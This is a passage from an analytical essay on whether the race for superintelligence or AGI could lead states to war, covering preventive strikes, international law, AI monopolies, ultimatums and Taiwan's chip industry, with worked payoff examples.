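Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. People who want their country to race assume that superintelligence could overpower a superpower's military. If so, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would bring such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that neither raced, and races only if it expects the other to. That is a much easier problem than Root's one-off prisoner's dilemma, where trust would not help.

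Their argument assumes that both governments understand the danger. A simple case shows what happens if they don't. Suppose two states each value their present situation at 100. A superintelligence that works would raise this to 150 for both, because the builder would share the gains equally, so neither state has a reason to fight over the gains or to fear domination. One that escapes control would leave both with nothing.

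If the chance of losing control is r, building is worth (1 − r) × 150, which is more than 100 only if r is below one third. So if the two states agree about r, they agree about whether to build or stop. They can conflict only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of one third.

Suppose the first state, A, estimates r at 50%, while B, which is building the system, estimates it at 2%. B's project is then worth 147 to B but 75 to A. Suppose also that a war would reduce each side's payoff by 15, and that an attack has an 80% chance of stopping the project for good. Attacking is worth 80 to A (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 − 15), which is more than the 75 it gets if the project goes ahead, so A attacks unless B backs down.

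A would not attack if its losses from the war exceeded 20, as they surely would in a nuclear war. Even a government that gave humanity a 50% chance of survival might not attack. Yudkowsky disagrees largely because he thinks disaster is close to certain. If disaster were certain, B's project would be worth nothing to A, and A would prefer any war with losses below 80 to letting B finish.

If B knew that A was sincere, it would expect an attack if it refused and would do better to stop. But a rival that only wanted to win the race would make the same threat. Miller's fictional president was willing to lie about the danger for this reason. Suppose B would be left with 30 if A used the halt to build its own superintelligence and dominate the world (about 29 on average, since B thinks A's system also has a 2% chance of escaping control). The table shows B's choice when B is certain that A will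 attack if it refuses.

| What B expects A to do if B stops | Value of stopping | Value of refusing | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop as well | 100 | 94 | Stops |
| Stop or build, with equal chances | 65 | 66 | Refuses |
| Build | 29 | 38 | Refuses |

B will stop building only if it is at least 60% confident that A will stop too. Below that, no threat of attack will make B stop, however credible, because B thinks it is being asked to surrender. Even if B trusts A completely, it will keep building if it puts the chance of an attack below about 89%.

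A can stop first and let B's inspectors check. If A is sincere, it gives up little by stopping, since it thinks that building superintelligence itself would leave it worse off than it is now. A bluffer that privately shares B's estimate of 2% would give up a project it values at 147. An early, verified halt therefore gives B evidence of A's sincerity that a speech could not. Yudkowsky calls for this when he writes that China must be able to see that the United States isn't seeking an advantage. The signal would be weaker if American officials disagreed among themselves about the danger, or if an election was due.

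Inspectors would also need to be able to tell whether A had stopped. Katzke and Futerman think this would be possible, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic. They think military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking one means exposing the secrets of the other. A huge training run is easier to recognise than most military uses of AI, which supports Katzke and Futerman's view, but only while superintelligence still requires such a run.

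Estimates as far apart as 50% and 2% are realistic. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and they cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20% for a catastrophe. MIRI's own researchers put the risk much higher. Most of these figures are below one third, so in the example both states would build. But the example treats extinction as no worse than losing everything one has today. If a government also cared about future generations, and counted extinction as a loss nine times as large as the value of the present (−900 instead of 0), it would want to stop at any risk above about 5%.

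Governments could also disagree about the benefits of AI. In a forum discussion of the TIME article, one reader pointed out that anyone who expects AI to cure ageing would blame a thirty-year ban for roughly two to four billion deaths. Another put the risk of ruin at about 1% and warned of "GPU imperialism", which is roughly how B would see A's actions.

### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter makes two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 42 lets the Security Council order military action against a threat to the peace.

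Self-defence is a weak legal justification for a war to halt AI development. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike just before an attack lands, and they usually take their test from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada when British forces burned it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A preemptive attack can sometimes pass this test, but a preventive one fails almost by definition, because the attacker acts while there is still time to do something else.

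In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the American government argued for a looser definition of imminence when terrorists or hostile states might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. Under a loose enough definition, an intelligence explosion might count as imminent at the last chance to stop it. But an armed attack would still have to be on the way, and a country whose AI might escape isn't attacking anyone. A country that builds AI to dominate others may be closer to doing so, though General Anderson's claim that building a dangerous force is itself an act of war has never become law.

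Yudkowsky once cited Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor as a precedent for striking a country that had joined no agreement. It is a precedent for such a strike but not for its legality, since the Security Council, with the United States voting in favor, unanimously condemned the attack in 1981 as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

International law recognises emergencies that nobody intends. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the shore. No government protested, and lawyers now cite the case as an example of "necessity". But Britain bombed only a wreck, and necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state.

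The remaining legal route is the Security Council, which has broad freedom to decide what counts as a threat to international peace. In 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic such a threat, although no army was involved, so it could presumably do the same for a runaway AI project. It could then authorise the strike on North Korea that Yudkowsky describes, if nine of its fifteen members agreed and none of the five permanent members used its veto. It could not authorise a strike on the United States, China or Russia, because each would veto a strike on itself. The Council could therefore lawfully enforce a worldwide halt against most countries, but it could not authorise a war between the United States and China to win the AI race.

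A treaty like MIRI's would bind only the countries that sign it. A member can agree in advance to inspections and to having its chips switched off, though lawyers disagree about whether it can agree in advance to being bombed. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained through unlawful threats or force is void, so bombing a country until it signed would not legally bind it.

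Yudkowsky wants governments to announce well in advance exactly what they will bomb, so that nobody starts a war by accident. Unless the Security Council had already approved the policy, the announcement itself would break international law, because the UN Charter bans threats as well as attacks, and the International Court of Justice reasoned in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be.

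### Whether it could be right

An illegal war might still be morally justified. The main writers on the morality of preventive force discussed armies, terrorists and nuclear weapons but not AI, so applying their tests to AI requires inference.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that Webster's test was too strict. He held that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met this standard in 1967. He rejected wars to preserve the balance of power, because power is always shifting and a state that may fight over every shift would always have a reason for war. That counts heavily against attacking a rival merely because it is winning the AI race.

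Walzer's test has less clear implications for a war to enforce a halt. The danger may be far greater than anything Israel faced, but nobody intends it, and the researchers in the data centre would die with everyone else. Hostile intent can't be essential in every case, because in ordinary life people are permitted to use some force against an innocent person who is about to cause a disaster by accident. Intent is still useful in Walzer's test because outsiders can look for evidence of intentions and preparations. Without such evidence, the attacker can rely only on its own theory about how AI will behave.

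In "Preventive War" (2004), David Luban argues that letting every state attack growing threats would lead to more wars, because many pairs of hostile neighbours could each reasonably see the other as the threat. He makes an exception for rogue states, meaning militaristic ones with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it, and growing means to do harm. North Korea might qualify, but a peaceful democracy that declined to join the halt would not, even though its superintelligence would be just as deadly if Yudkowsky is right.

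Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more willing to permit preventive force, but they want institutions to control it. "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004) proposes that a state first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review after the war. If the review found its claims false, the state would be penalized. If the Council blocked the request, the state could take it to a coalition of democracies on similar terms. These rules are meant to hold leaders accountable for exaggerating, which the invasion of Iraq had just shown to be a real problem.

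Parts of this would suit a halt on AI very well. A bluffer like the one that B fears would hesitate to open its files and accept a penalty. But the coalition of democracies is an odd fit, because no halt can work without China. The review would also be harder to carry out than one concerning nuclear weapons. Inspectors in Iraq could establish that there were no weapons. After a strike on a data centre, they could establish how many chips it had held and perhaps what the chips were doing, but not whether the system would have killed everyone. A leader who had wildly exaggerated the danger would therefore probably never be found out.

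Much of the disagreement is about whether a small chance of extinction can outweigh deaths that are certain or much more likely. In the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article, one reader thought his proposals would be "deranged" if the risk were 1%. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million.

The reply should instead compare the harm a particular strike might cause with how much that strike lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose that a project has a 2% chance of causing extinction, that a strike has an 80% chance of stopping it, and that there is a 25% chance that nobody else later builds the same thing. The strike then lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 32 million lives. If the strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the expected toll is 10 million, and the strike looks justified. If the chance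 of nuclear war is 5%, the expected toll is 50 million, and the strike looks terrible. If the project's chance of causing extinction is 50% instead of 2%, the strike is equivalent to saving 800 million lives, and it would look justified even if nuclear war was quite likely.

No government knows any of these numbers to within a factor of five, and an error that large is enough to reverse the answer. Counting future generations makes the problem worse, because if extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, almost any probability of it justifies almost any war. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed rather than give in to the demand.

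One can accept this and still think that a 20% risk of extinction is nothing like a mugging. People rightly go to great lengths to avoid much smaller risks, and Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators act on dangers hundreds of times less likely. But those regulators mostly impose costs on companies in their own country, and they don't bomb foreign reactors that fail inspections. A high risk estimate is a good argument for an expensive treaty but a weaker one for a war, because a war brings its own catastrophic risk.

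Walzer did allow a country to break even basic moral rules in what he called supreme emergencies. His example was Britain in 1940, when a Nazi victory was close and would have been unspeakably bad. He insisted on both conditions because leaders easily persuade themselves that a distant danger is bad enough to excuse anything. Human extinction would be worse than a Nazi victory, but whether it is close depends on forecasts about AI that well-informed people still dispute.

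Luban worries most about precedent, which would matter here even if the first strike was justified. A successful attack on a North Korean data centre would show other governments that a large cluster of chips can be a lawful or at least excusable target. China could then cite the danger of superintelligence to attack chip factories in Taiwan, and the United States could cite it to cripple a Chinese company that was selling better models. Strict thresholds would limit this, since anyone could ask whether the target had crossed them, but they would help much less if the attacker was also the one reporting the violation.

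The members might not stay frightened for as long as the halt requires. Scher and colleagues expect it to last until alignment research has a years-long record of success, which could take decades. The United States and China would meanwhile keep their chips and old models. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that abandoned the agreement would already know where most of the world's chips were, and would have a good excuse to bomb anyone else who tried to build superintelligence.

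## War to keep an AI monopoly

The first country to build AGI might attack a second country that was still trying to build it, because a rival with AGI could take away much of the power the first had just gained. Burdette and Demelash judged war unlikely, but more likely if a state was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to prevent one. Most of the debate about sabotage instead treats the runner-up as the likely attacker.

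### The RAND analysis

Burdette and Demelash asked whether the race for AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. They set aside the technical question of whether AGI is coming and considered what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. They worked out what makes a preventive attack more or less tempting, then applied this to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter by one of the founders of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables they used:

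- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- what each of them would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable

The last variable covers more than war, because a state may also fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands, as Austria-Hungary feared Russia would in 1914.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Leaders who believed all this might gamble on an attack if they thought it wouldn't set off a general war. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

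Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI could become might make war more likely, but keeping officials ignorant isn't safe either, because one alarming report could convince them of AI's potential before they had planned any alternative to attacking.

The wording of the main finding changed slightly between versions. In the working paper, preventive war was relatively more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this claim about preventive attacks instead, and describes only the probability of war as low. An attack need not become a war, so one can accept the low estimate and still expect a leader to sabotage its followers fairly often.

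### Why the leader may be readier to attack

A government that believes AGI is decisive in war has reason to fear a rival, whether the government is behind or already has AGI. But the belief makes an attack look likely to succeed with few losses only if the government already has AGI. This asymmetry is probably the best reason to accept Burdette and Demelash's comparison.

The earlier bargaining model shows how much it could matter. The table compares a trailing state that fears a rival's monopoly with a leader that fears losing its own. As before, d is 0.9, and war takes the same share of the prize from both sides in every later period. The chances of winning are invented.

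| | Trailing state | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war now | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance of winning after the shift | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Attacks if war costs less than this, and the rival would later bargain as hard as it could | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Attacks if war costs less than this, and the rival would later concede as much as it could | 0.19 | 0.18 |

If both states expect hard bargaining, the leader will accept twice the losses in a war that the trailing state would, even though the leader's chance of winning falls by slightly less than the trailing state's. The leader has more to gain from fighting now because it would probably win. If both expect generous bargaining, this difference disappears, because a trailing state that reached parity would still have good reason to avoid a war and could leave the leader a large share. In that case, the leader is more dangerous than the trailing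 state only if AI has reduced the losses the leader would suffer by attacking.

AI may well make it easier to attack some targets. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in this year's war on Iran, and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. Today's AI, which is well short of AGI on most definitions, already helps plan a large bombing campaign. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and faster planning would not reduce the damage that a nuclear-armed follower could do in return.

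The leader also has fewer doubts to deter it from attacking. In the earlier example, the rival had an even chance of being able to build the system, of gaining military power from it and of being willing to use that power. The chance of a dangerous shift was therefore one in eight, well below the 0.26 at which attacking became worthwhile. If the leader has learned from its own AGI that such a system brings military power, the chance rises to one in four. If the follower then steals a working copy, the chance rises to one in two.

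However, having AGI could also reassure the leader. CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a competitive cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. A leader that found its AGI disappointing would have little reason to fear somebody else's. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI can strengthen the pressure to attack but can also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure. Reaching AGI would remove some of that uncertainty, which could make war more or less likely depending on what the leader found.

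### Attack as non-proliferation

A leader would also find it easier than a runner-up to justify an attack. A runner-up that bombs the leading project looks as if it is trying to win the race, whereas a leader can say that it is stopping the spread of a dangerous technology. That claim might be partly true, because even a runner-up that never overtakes the leader might skip safety work in its hurry, lose control of its system, or let terrorists get hold of it.

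In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner presents American leadership as the way to reach a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence. He may be right that rules are easier to establish when one country is far ahead, but that country would be asking others to give up a technology it kept for itself. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar inequality, and most countries accepted it, partly because it promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. China joined only in 1992, long after it had its own bomb. It would be surprising if China agreed to go without AGI permanently on worse terms than the treaty offered.

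The non-proliferation argument also has no natural end, because after stopping the second country, the leader would have to stop the third and the fourth as AGI became cheaper to build. If five countries tried in turn, and each attempt carried a 5% risk of war, the total risk would be about 23%. A leader that wanted to keep its monopoly for decades would therefore be accepting a much higher risk of war than it faced in the first confrontation.

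### Would the monopoly last long enough to use?

A leader has a preventive motive for war only if it expects to decline, and it may not expect that while its AI is improving quickly. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability every month for a year after it reaches AGI, then levels off. A follower reaches AGI six months later and follows the same growth path.

| Months since the leader reached AGI | Leader's AI compared with the follower's |
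|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times as capable |
| 6 | 64 times |
| 12 | 64 times |
| 15 | 8 times |
| 18 | Equal |

The leader's advantage starts to shrink only after a year, when the follower has already had AGI for six months. To keep its monopoly, the leader would have to attack in the first six months, while its advantage was still growing and it had no grievance. If its AI never levelled off, the leader would stay 64 times as capable as the follower and have even less reason to fight. If AI capability doubled every year instead of every month, a six-month lead would make the leader only 1.4 times as capable, and so small an advantage would hardly justify a war.

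So the leader's advantage has to be large enough that it could attack with little harm to itself, and the leader has to expect to lose that advantage soon. Both conditions hold only in a fairly narrow range of cases. The strongest objection is that the ratio between the leader's and the follower's capabilities may not matter much. A follower whose AI was a sixty-fourth as capable as the leader's might still be able to repair its nuclear deterrent or build a biological weapon. A leader that wanted to dictate to everyone would then fear any follower, however far behind.

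A leader that was still growing could also gain a great deal from a short delay. If sabotage in the fifth month set the follower back by another six months, the leader's advantage would reach a factor of 4,096 before the follower began to grow. A delay after the leader had levelled off would only postpone equality. The leader therefore has another reason to act early, and to choose quiet sabotage, which it could repeat, over open war.

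But the leader may not be able to turn its AI into military power in time. If new weapons take a year to design and build, the first arrive six months after the monopoly in the table has ended. Cyber weapons would be ready sooner, but they couldn't destroy a submarine. Weisiger argues that the advantages of moving first are smaller than people expect, because armies competing in war adapt in ways that leave even a perfect intelligence few chances of an easy strategic victory. He adds that policymakers who agree will see less point in secrecy and a headlong race. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resilience against cyberattack. Most of these would help a follower survive a first strike about as much as they would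 help a leader deliver one.

Theft could end the monopoly even sooner. IAPS expects China to track American projects closely and doubts that American security will be good enough to prevent this. Spies who can watch a project also have a good chance of copying it. Once the follower has a copy, the leader would have to destroy enough of the follower's chips to make the copy useless.

The leading state might not know that it had a monopoly. CNAS describes four phases in the race: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. It warns that these phases could blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can observe. Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* similarly suggests that people may not grasp the strategic implications of their latest technology before the next one arrives. A government might recognise its monopoly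 only after losing it, or wrongly believe that it still had one and attack a country that could already match it.

### Followers that can retaliate

China is the follower that the United States has most reason to fear, and it has nuclear weapons. In the table of war costs, even a leader that expected very hard bargaining would not attack if its losses from war exceeded 80% of the prize's value, and nuclear retaliation against its cities could easily cause losses that large. Unless AI could reliably disarm China, which Fearon doubts, the United States would let its AI monopoly lapse without a war, as it did with its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

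A leader could attack a non-nuclear country with much less risk than a nuclear-armed one, but it would rarely need to. Japan, South Korea, Germany and most other countries that might build AGI are American allies and depend on American chip designs. The United States could slow them down by refusing to sell them hardware, and many would prefer access to American AI to building their own. If China were the leader, these alternatives to war would give American allies less protection, though attacking them could bring in the United States.

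This doesn't settle what would happen if the leading country's AI predicted that a disarming strike would work. A president might reasonably distrust the plan because nobody could test it, but might also trust it too much after watching the same system solve one problem after another. The low estimate depends heavily on how governments would treat such advice, and there is no good evidence about that yet.

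### Ultimatums

A country that led in AI but didn't want a war could demand that its rivals stop training advanced AI and threaten to attack if they refused. Bertrand Russell wanted the West to use its nuclear monopoly in roughly this way. An ultimatum avoids war if the other side gives in, and an AI monopoly would make the threat more frightening than most.

Whether the follower gives in depends on what it would be left with. Suppose reaching parity would be worth 0.5 to the follower, and an attack would leave it with 0.05.

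| What the leader leaves a follower that complies | Chance of attack needed to make the follower comply |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | Above 33% |
| 0.20 | Above 67% |
| 0.05 | No threat is enough |

A generous leader can therefore rely on a much weaker threat, but only if the follower believes the offer will last. Once the follower has stopped training and the leader has pulled further ahead, the follower cannot hold the leader to the bargain, so it may treat any offer as worth 0.05. This is the usual commitment problem, made worse because compliance increases the leader's advantage. Unless the leader can make its promise believable, an ultimatum to a great power is quite likely to fail.

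An ultimatum also gives the follower time to hide its chips, copy its models and put its nuclear forces on alert. Suppose a surprise attack would have an 80% chance of stopping the project, and an attack after a warning only 50%. An ultimatum would be more likely to stop the project than a surprise attack only if the chance of compliance were above 60%. A leader that wanted to avoid war would accept a lower chance of compliance, but one that cared only about keeping its monopoly might attack without warning. Followers would know this, so a leader known to be considering an ultimatum could provoke a crisis without issuing one.

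The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is an encouraging precedent in some ways. President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba at a time when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev agreed. But Kennedy also had to promise publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. American forces could also photograph the missile sites from aircraft and watch from ships as the missiles left. A country leading in AI that demanded that a rival stop training AI would find it much harder to check compliance, and it would be asking the rival to give up future power instead of weapons placed in another country.

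The leader could ask for less, such as inspections or a limit on the number of chips in one place. It could also skip the public demand and use sanctions and sabotage until the follower slowed down. The follower could sabotage the leader in return, and mutual sabotage is the equilibrium in Root's one-off game. The leader would probably do better in such an exchange, but it would also have the more valuable project to lose. This kind of low-level conflict seems much more likely than an open ultimatum, because neither government would have to back down in public.

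### Other routes from AI to war

A preventive attack is only one way AI might cause a war. In a July 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak considered six pathways and judged each unlikely to lead to a major war. Several commonly discussed routes to war would become more dangerous during an AI monopoly, even if the leader had no plan to attack.

A country behind in AI that feared a disarming strike might let machines launch its nuclear weapons, and a false alarm could then start a war that no one had chosen. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites this as evidence of a growing international consensus. But they reached that agreement when neither country faced a rival with an AI monopoly,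 and a government that expected to lose its deterrent within months might reconsider.

A country that could fight mostly with machines might also start more wars because fewer of its own soldiers would die. That is plausible for small wars against weak opponents, but much less so for wars between nuclear powers, whose leaders mainly fear for their cities. The risk of war through confusion is harder to dismiss. Cotton-Barratt warns that leaders with little time and unfamiliar technology could make serious mistakes even while behaving reasonably. Such mistakes could lead to war even if no one wanted a monopoly or was sure that one existed.

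These routes could also combine. A leader might sabotage a follower without wanting war, and the follower might mistake the sabotage for the start of a disarming strike. An estimate limited to deliberate preventive wars would miss a war that started this way, even though the leader's motive was preventive.

### Has 2026 changed the estimate?

The low estimate makes sense if several unlikely things have to coincide. Suppose that a war requires all four of Burdette and Demelash's variables to favor an attack, and that each has a 30% chance of doing so. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.8%. But a leader who believes that AGI is decisive will also tend to think that an attack would work, that its consequences would be acceptable, and that a rival with AGI would be intolerable. If a leader has a 30% chance of holding the first belief, and each of the other three is 60%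 likely given the first, the chance of all four is about 6.5%, eight times as high. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the estimate depends heavily on what leaders believe.

Some of this year's developments raise the estimate. AI now does much of the engineering behind new AI, which makes a fast shift in power easier to imagine than it was when Burdette and Demelash wrote. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as itself a danger, because it drives an all-out race. The second war on Iran also showed that American leaders will use force repeatedly to stop a rival from getting a technology they fear. That is relevant to whether a monopolist would attack weaker followers, but much less relevant to whether it would attack China,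 which could retaliate on a far larger scale.

Other developments make such a war less likely. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. The channel could make conflict look less inevitable and give the country that is behind a way to ask about the intent of an act of sabotage, though it won't remove the reason for a preventive war. The gap between American and Chinese AI also appears to be only a few months. If it stays that small and progress doesn't accelerate sharply, neither country will have a monopoly for long enough to plan a war around it.

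## War to reach transformative AI sooner

A state with no AI monopoly to protect might still fight to speed up its own AI development. It could try to seize something it needs, attack whoever was holding it back, or start a war because it expects war to make its scientists work faster. It would most likely fight over chips, and Taiwan makes most of the best ones.

### Taiwan's chips

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's. It makes over 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its share is lower by a broader measure: in the second quarter of 2026 it took 72.5% of the sales of companies that only make chips for others, a record according to Focus Taiwan.

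The research firm TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking would fall from 80% to 66% by 2026 as the United States and Japan built their own factories (Taipei Times, 2023). But TrendForce counted several older generations of chip as advanced, so Taiwan could still have a near-monopoly on the newest chips even if the forecast was accurate.

American factories will reduce this dependence slowly. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, reports that current projects should raise American capacity by about half by 2030, to only about 10% of world output. Chips made in Arizona also have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final assembly step. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

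Energy and minerals are less likely causes of war. A country short of electricity can build power stations much more cheaply than it can conquer a neighbour. Conquest is a better way to get minerals, since an occupier can extract them from a captured mine. But China's power over rare earths, which it has used against the United States, comes largely from its refineries, and refineries are harder to capture in working order than mines.

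### Could China capture the factories?

In May 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling argued publicly that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China. China could perhaps take TSMC's factories, but it would have great difficulty running them.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that China could not reach the technological frontier just by seizing TSMC's factories, because they depend on foreign supplies. TSMC can't make its best chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It also needs specialised chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States and elsewhere. Pham and Scholten accept that if TSMC could work with Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would be a reason to invade, because capturing them would bring China to the frontier. Domino Theory's *The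 Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* adds that the factories rely on hundreds of foreign engineers, constant deliveries and software updates, and that TSMC would lose all of these when a war began. It concludes that seizing TSMC would destroy it.

That is probably right for the first few years, but slightly overstated. Chinese engineers could study the captured machines, and some of TSMC's staff might cooperate, willingly or not, which could eventually help China's own chipmakers. But this would be of very little use to a government that thought the AI race would be over by 2030.

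### Who would lose more from a cut-off?

China could also slow American AI development by destroying or blockading Taiwan's chip factories. Hendrycks and colleagues think an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, because the West relies on Taiwan for new AI chips and China has already lost most of its access to them.

A rough calculation shows how far this might narrow the gap. Domino Theory estimates that in 2025 China produced AI chips equivalent to about 160,000 of Nvidia's best, compared with about 4 million for US companies, which have nearly all of their chips made in Taiwan. Suppose each country starts with one year's output, a ratio of 25 to 1. Taiwan then stops producing, the United States gets a tenth of its old supply from elsewhere, and China's output stays the same. After three years the United States has 5.2 million chips and China has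 640,000, a ratio of about 8 to 1. If China instead doubles its output every year, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

In this calculation, China narrows the gap considerably but doesn't overtake the leader. Even that would require China to expand its chip industry rapidly during a war, when foreign suppliers would probably refuse to service its equipment. The calculation leaves out imported and smuggled chips, and counting them would improve China's starting position.

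The wider economic damage, however, would probably be worse for China. A 2022 analysis for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11% and Chinese output by 16%, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026). China would therefore be accepting the deeper recession to improve its relative position in AI, which would appeal only to a government that thought AI would decide the balance of power.

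If China wanted AI sooner, a blockade would have one advantage over an invasion: China could offer to lift it in exchange for chips. China may already have hinted at this kind of pressure. The day after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea in 2025, the Chinese embassy posted online about a Chinese satellite system's coverage of the science park where TSMC has its headquarters. Domino Theory interprets the post as a warning about export controls. But a deal to lift a blockade in exchange for chips would be hard to maintain, because Washington could stop selling the chips once the blockade ended, and China would have to start another.

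The United States faces a similar difficulty. It might fight to protect its chip supply, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a war around the island could stop the chip factories even if nobody attacked them.

### Export controls

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it because China and the United States would both lose too much from a war. The American export controls of October 2022 weakened China's incentive to avoid one, because if China can't buy Taiwan's best chips anyway, it has less to lose by cutting off everyone else's supply. It would still lose the many ordinary chips that Taiwan makes for phones and cars, which is one reason the estimate of 16% is so high.

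Dale Copeland argues, in Pham and Scholten's summary, that trade keeps the peace only if leaders expect it to continue. A state that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may be more willing to fight than one that never had them.

By this reasoning, loosening the controls should make war less likely, and the Trump administration has loosened them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump that a complete ban would send all of China's money to its own chipmaker, Huawei. Jake Sullivan, who designed the Biden administration's controls, objects that China's main problem is a lack of computing power, and that selling it chips solves that problem. Both could be right. The sales may make China less desperate but also bring it closer to catching up, which could frighten Washington.

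It is unclear how much the export controls on chips hold China back. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. It also cites a Brookings article suggesting that today's controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently. But Chinese companies complain of shortages, and according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked compute.

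### Japan in 1941

The American oil embargo on Japan is the worst precedent for export controls. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. Japan had been getting about four fifths of its oil from the United States, and its navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders could withdraw from their conquests, let the fleet run out of fuel, or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. They decided to seize the oil fields, and attacked Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering.

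Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. On one account, officials below him made it complete by refusing to release the money Japan needed to buy oil. Chip controls could become harsher in the same way, through licensing decisions that no president reviewed closely.

China's position is similar, since in both cases the United States withheld something vital that a weaker neighbour also produced. But the cases also differ in several ways, most of which make war less likely today.

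- Oil burns and chips don't. A Japan without oil would soon have had no working navy. A China without new American chips keeps the ones it has, and its AI goes on improving, only more slowly.
- Japan could use what it captured. The Dutch and British wrecked many of the wells, but by 1943 the fields were producing about three quarters of their pre-war output. Nobody expects that of TSMC.
- Japan wanted to buy. China has discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips Washington allows, and in November 2025 it banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres.
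- China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

China's claim to Taiwan makes war more likely. Its leaders regard the island as part of their country and would want it even if it had never made a chip, whereas Japan had no particular claim to the Dutch East Indies.

Japan's later loss of the oil is also discouraging for anyone who would fight for inputs. Japan captured the oil fields but couldn't protect the route home. American submarines sank the tankers, and by 1945 almost none of the oil was reaching Japan.

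### Does AI make a war over Taiwan more likely?

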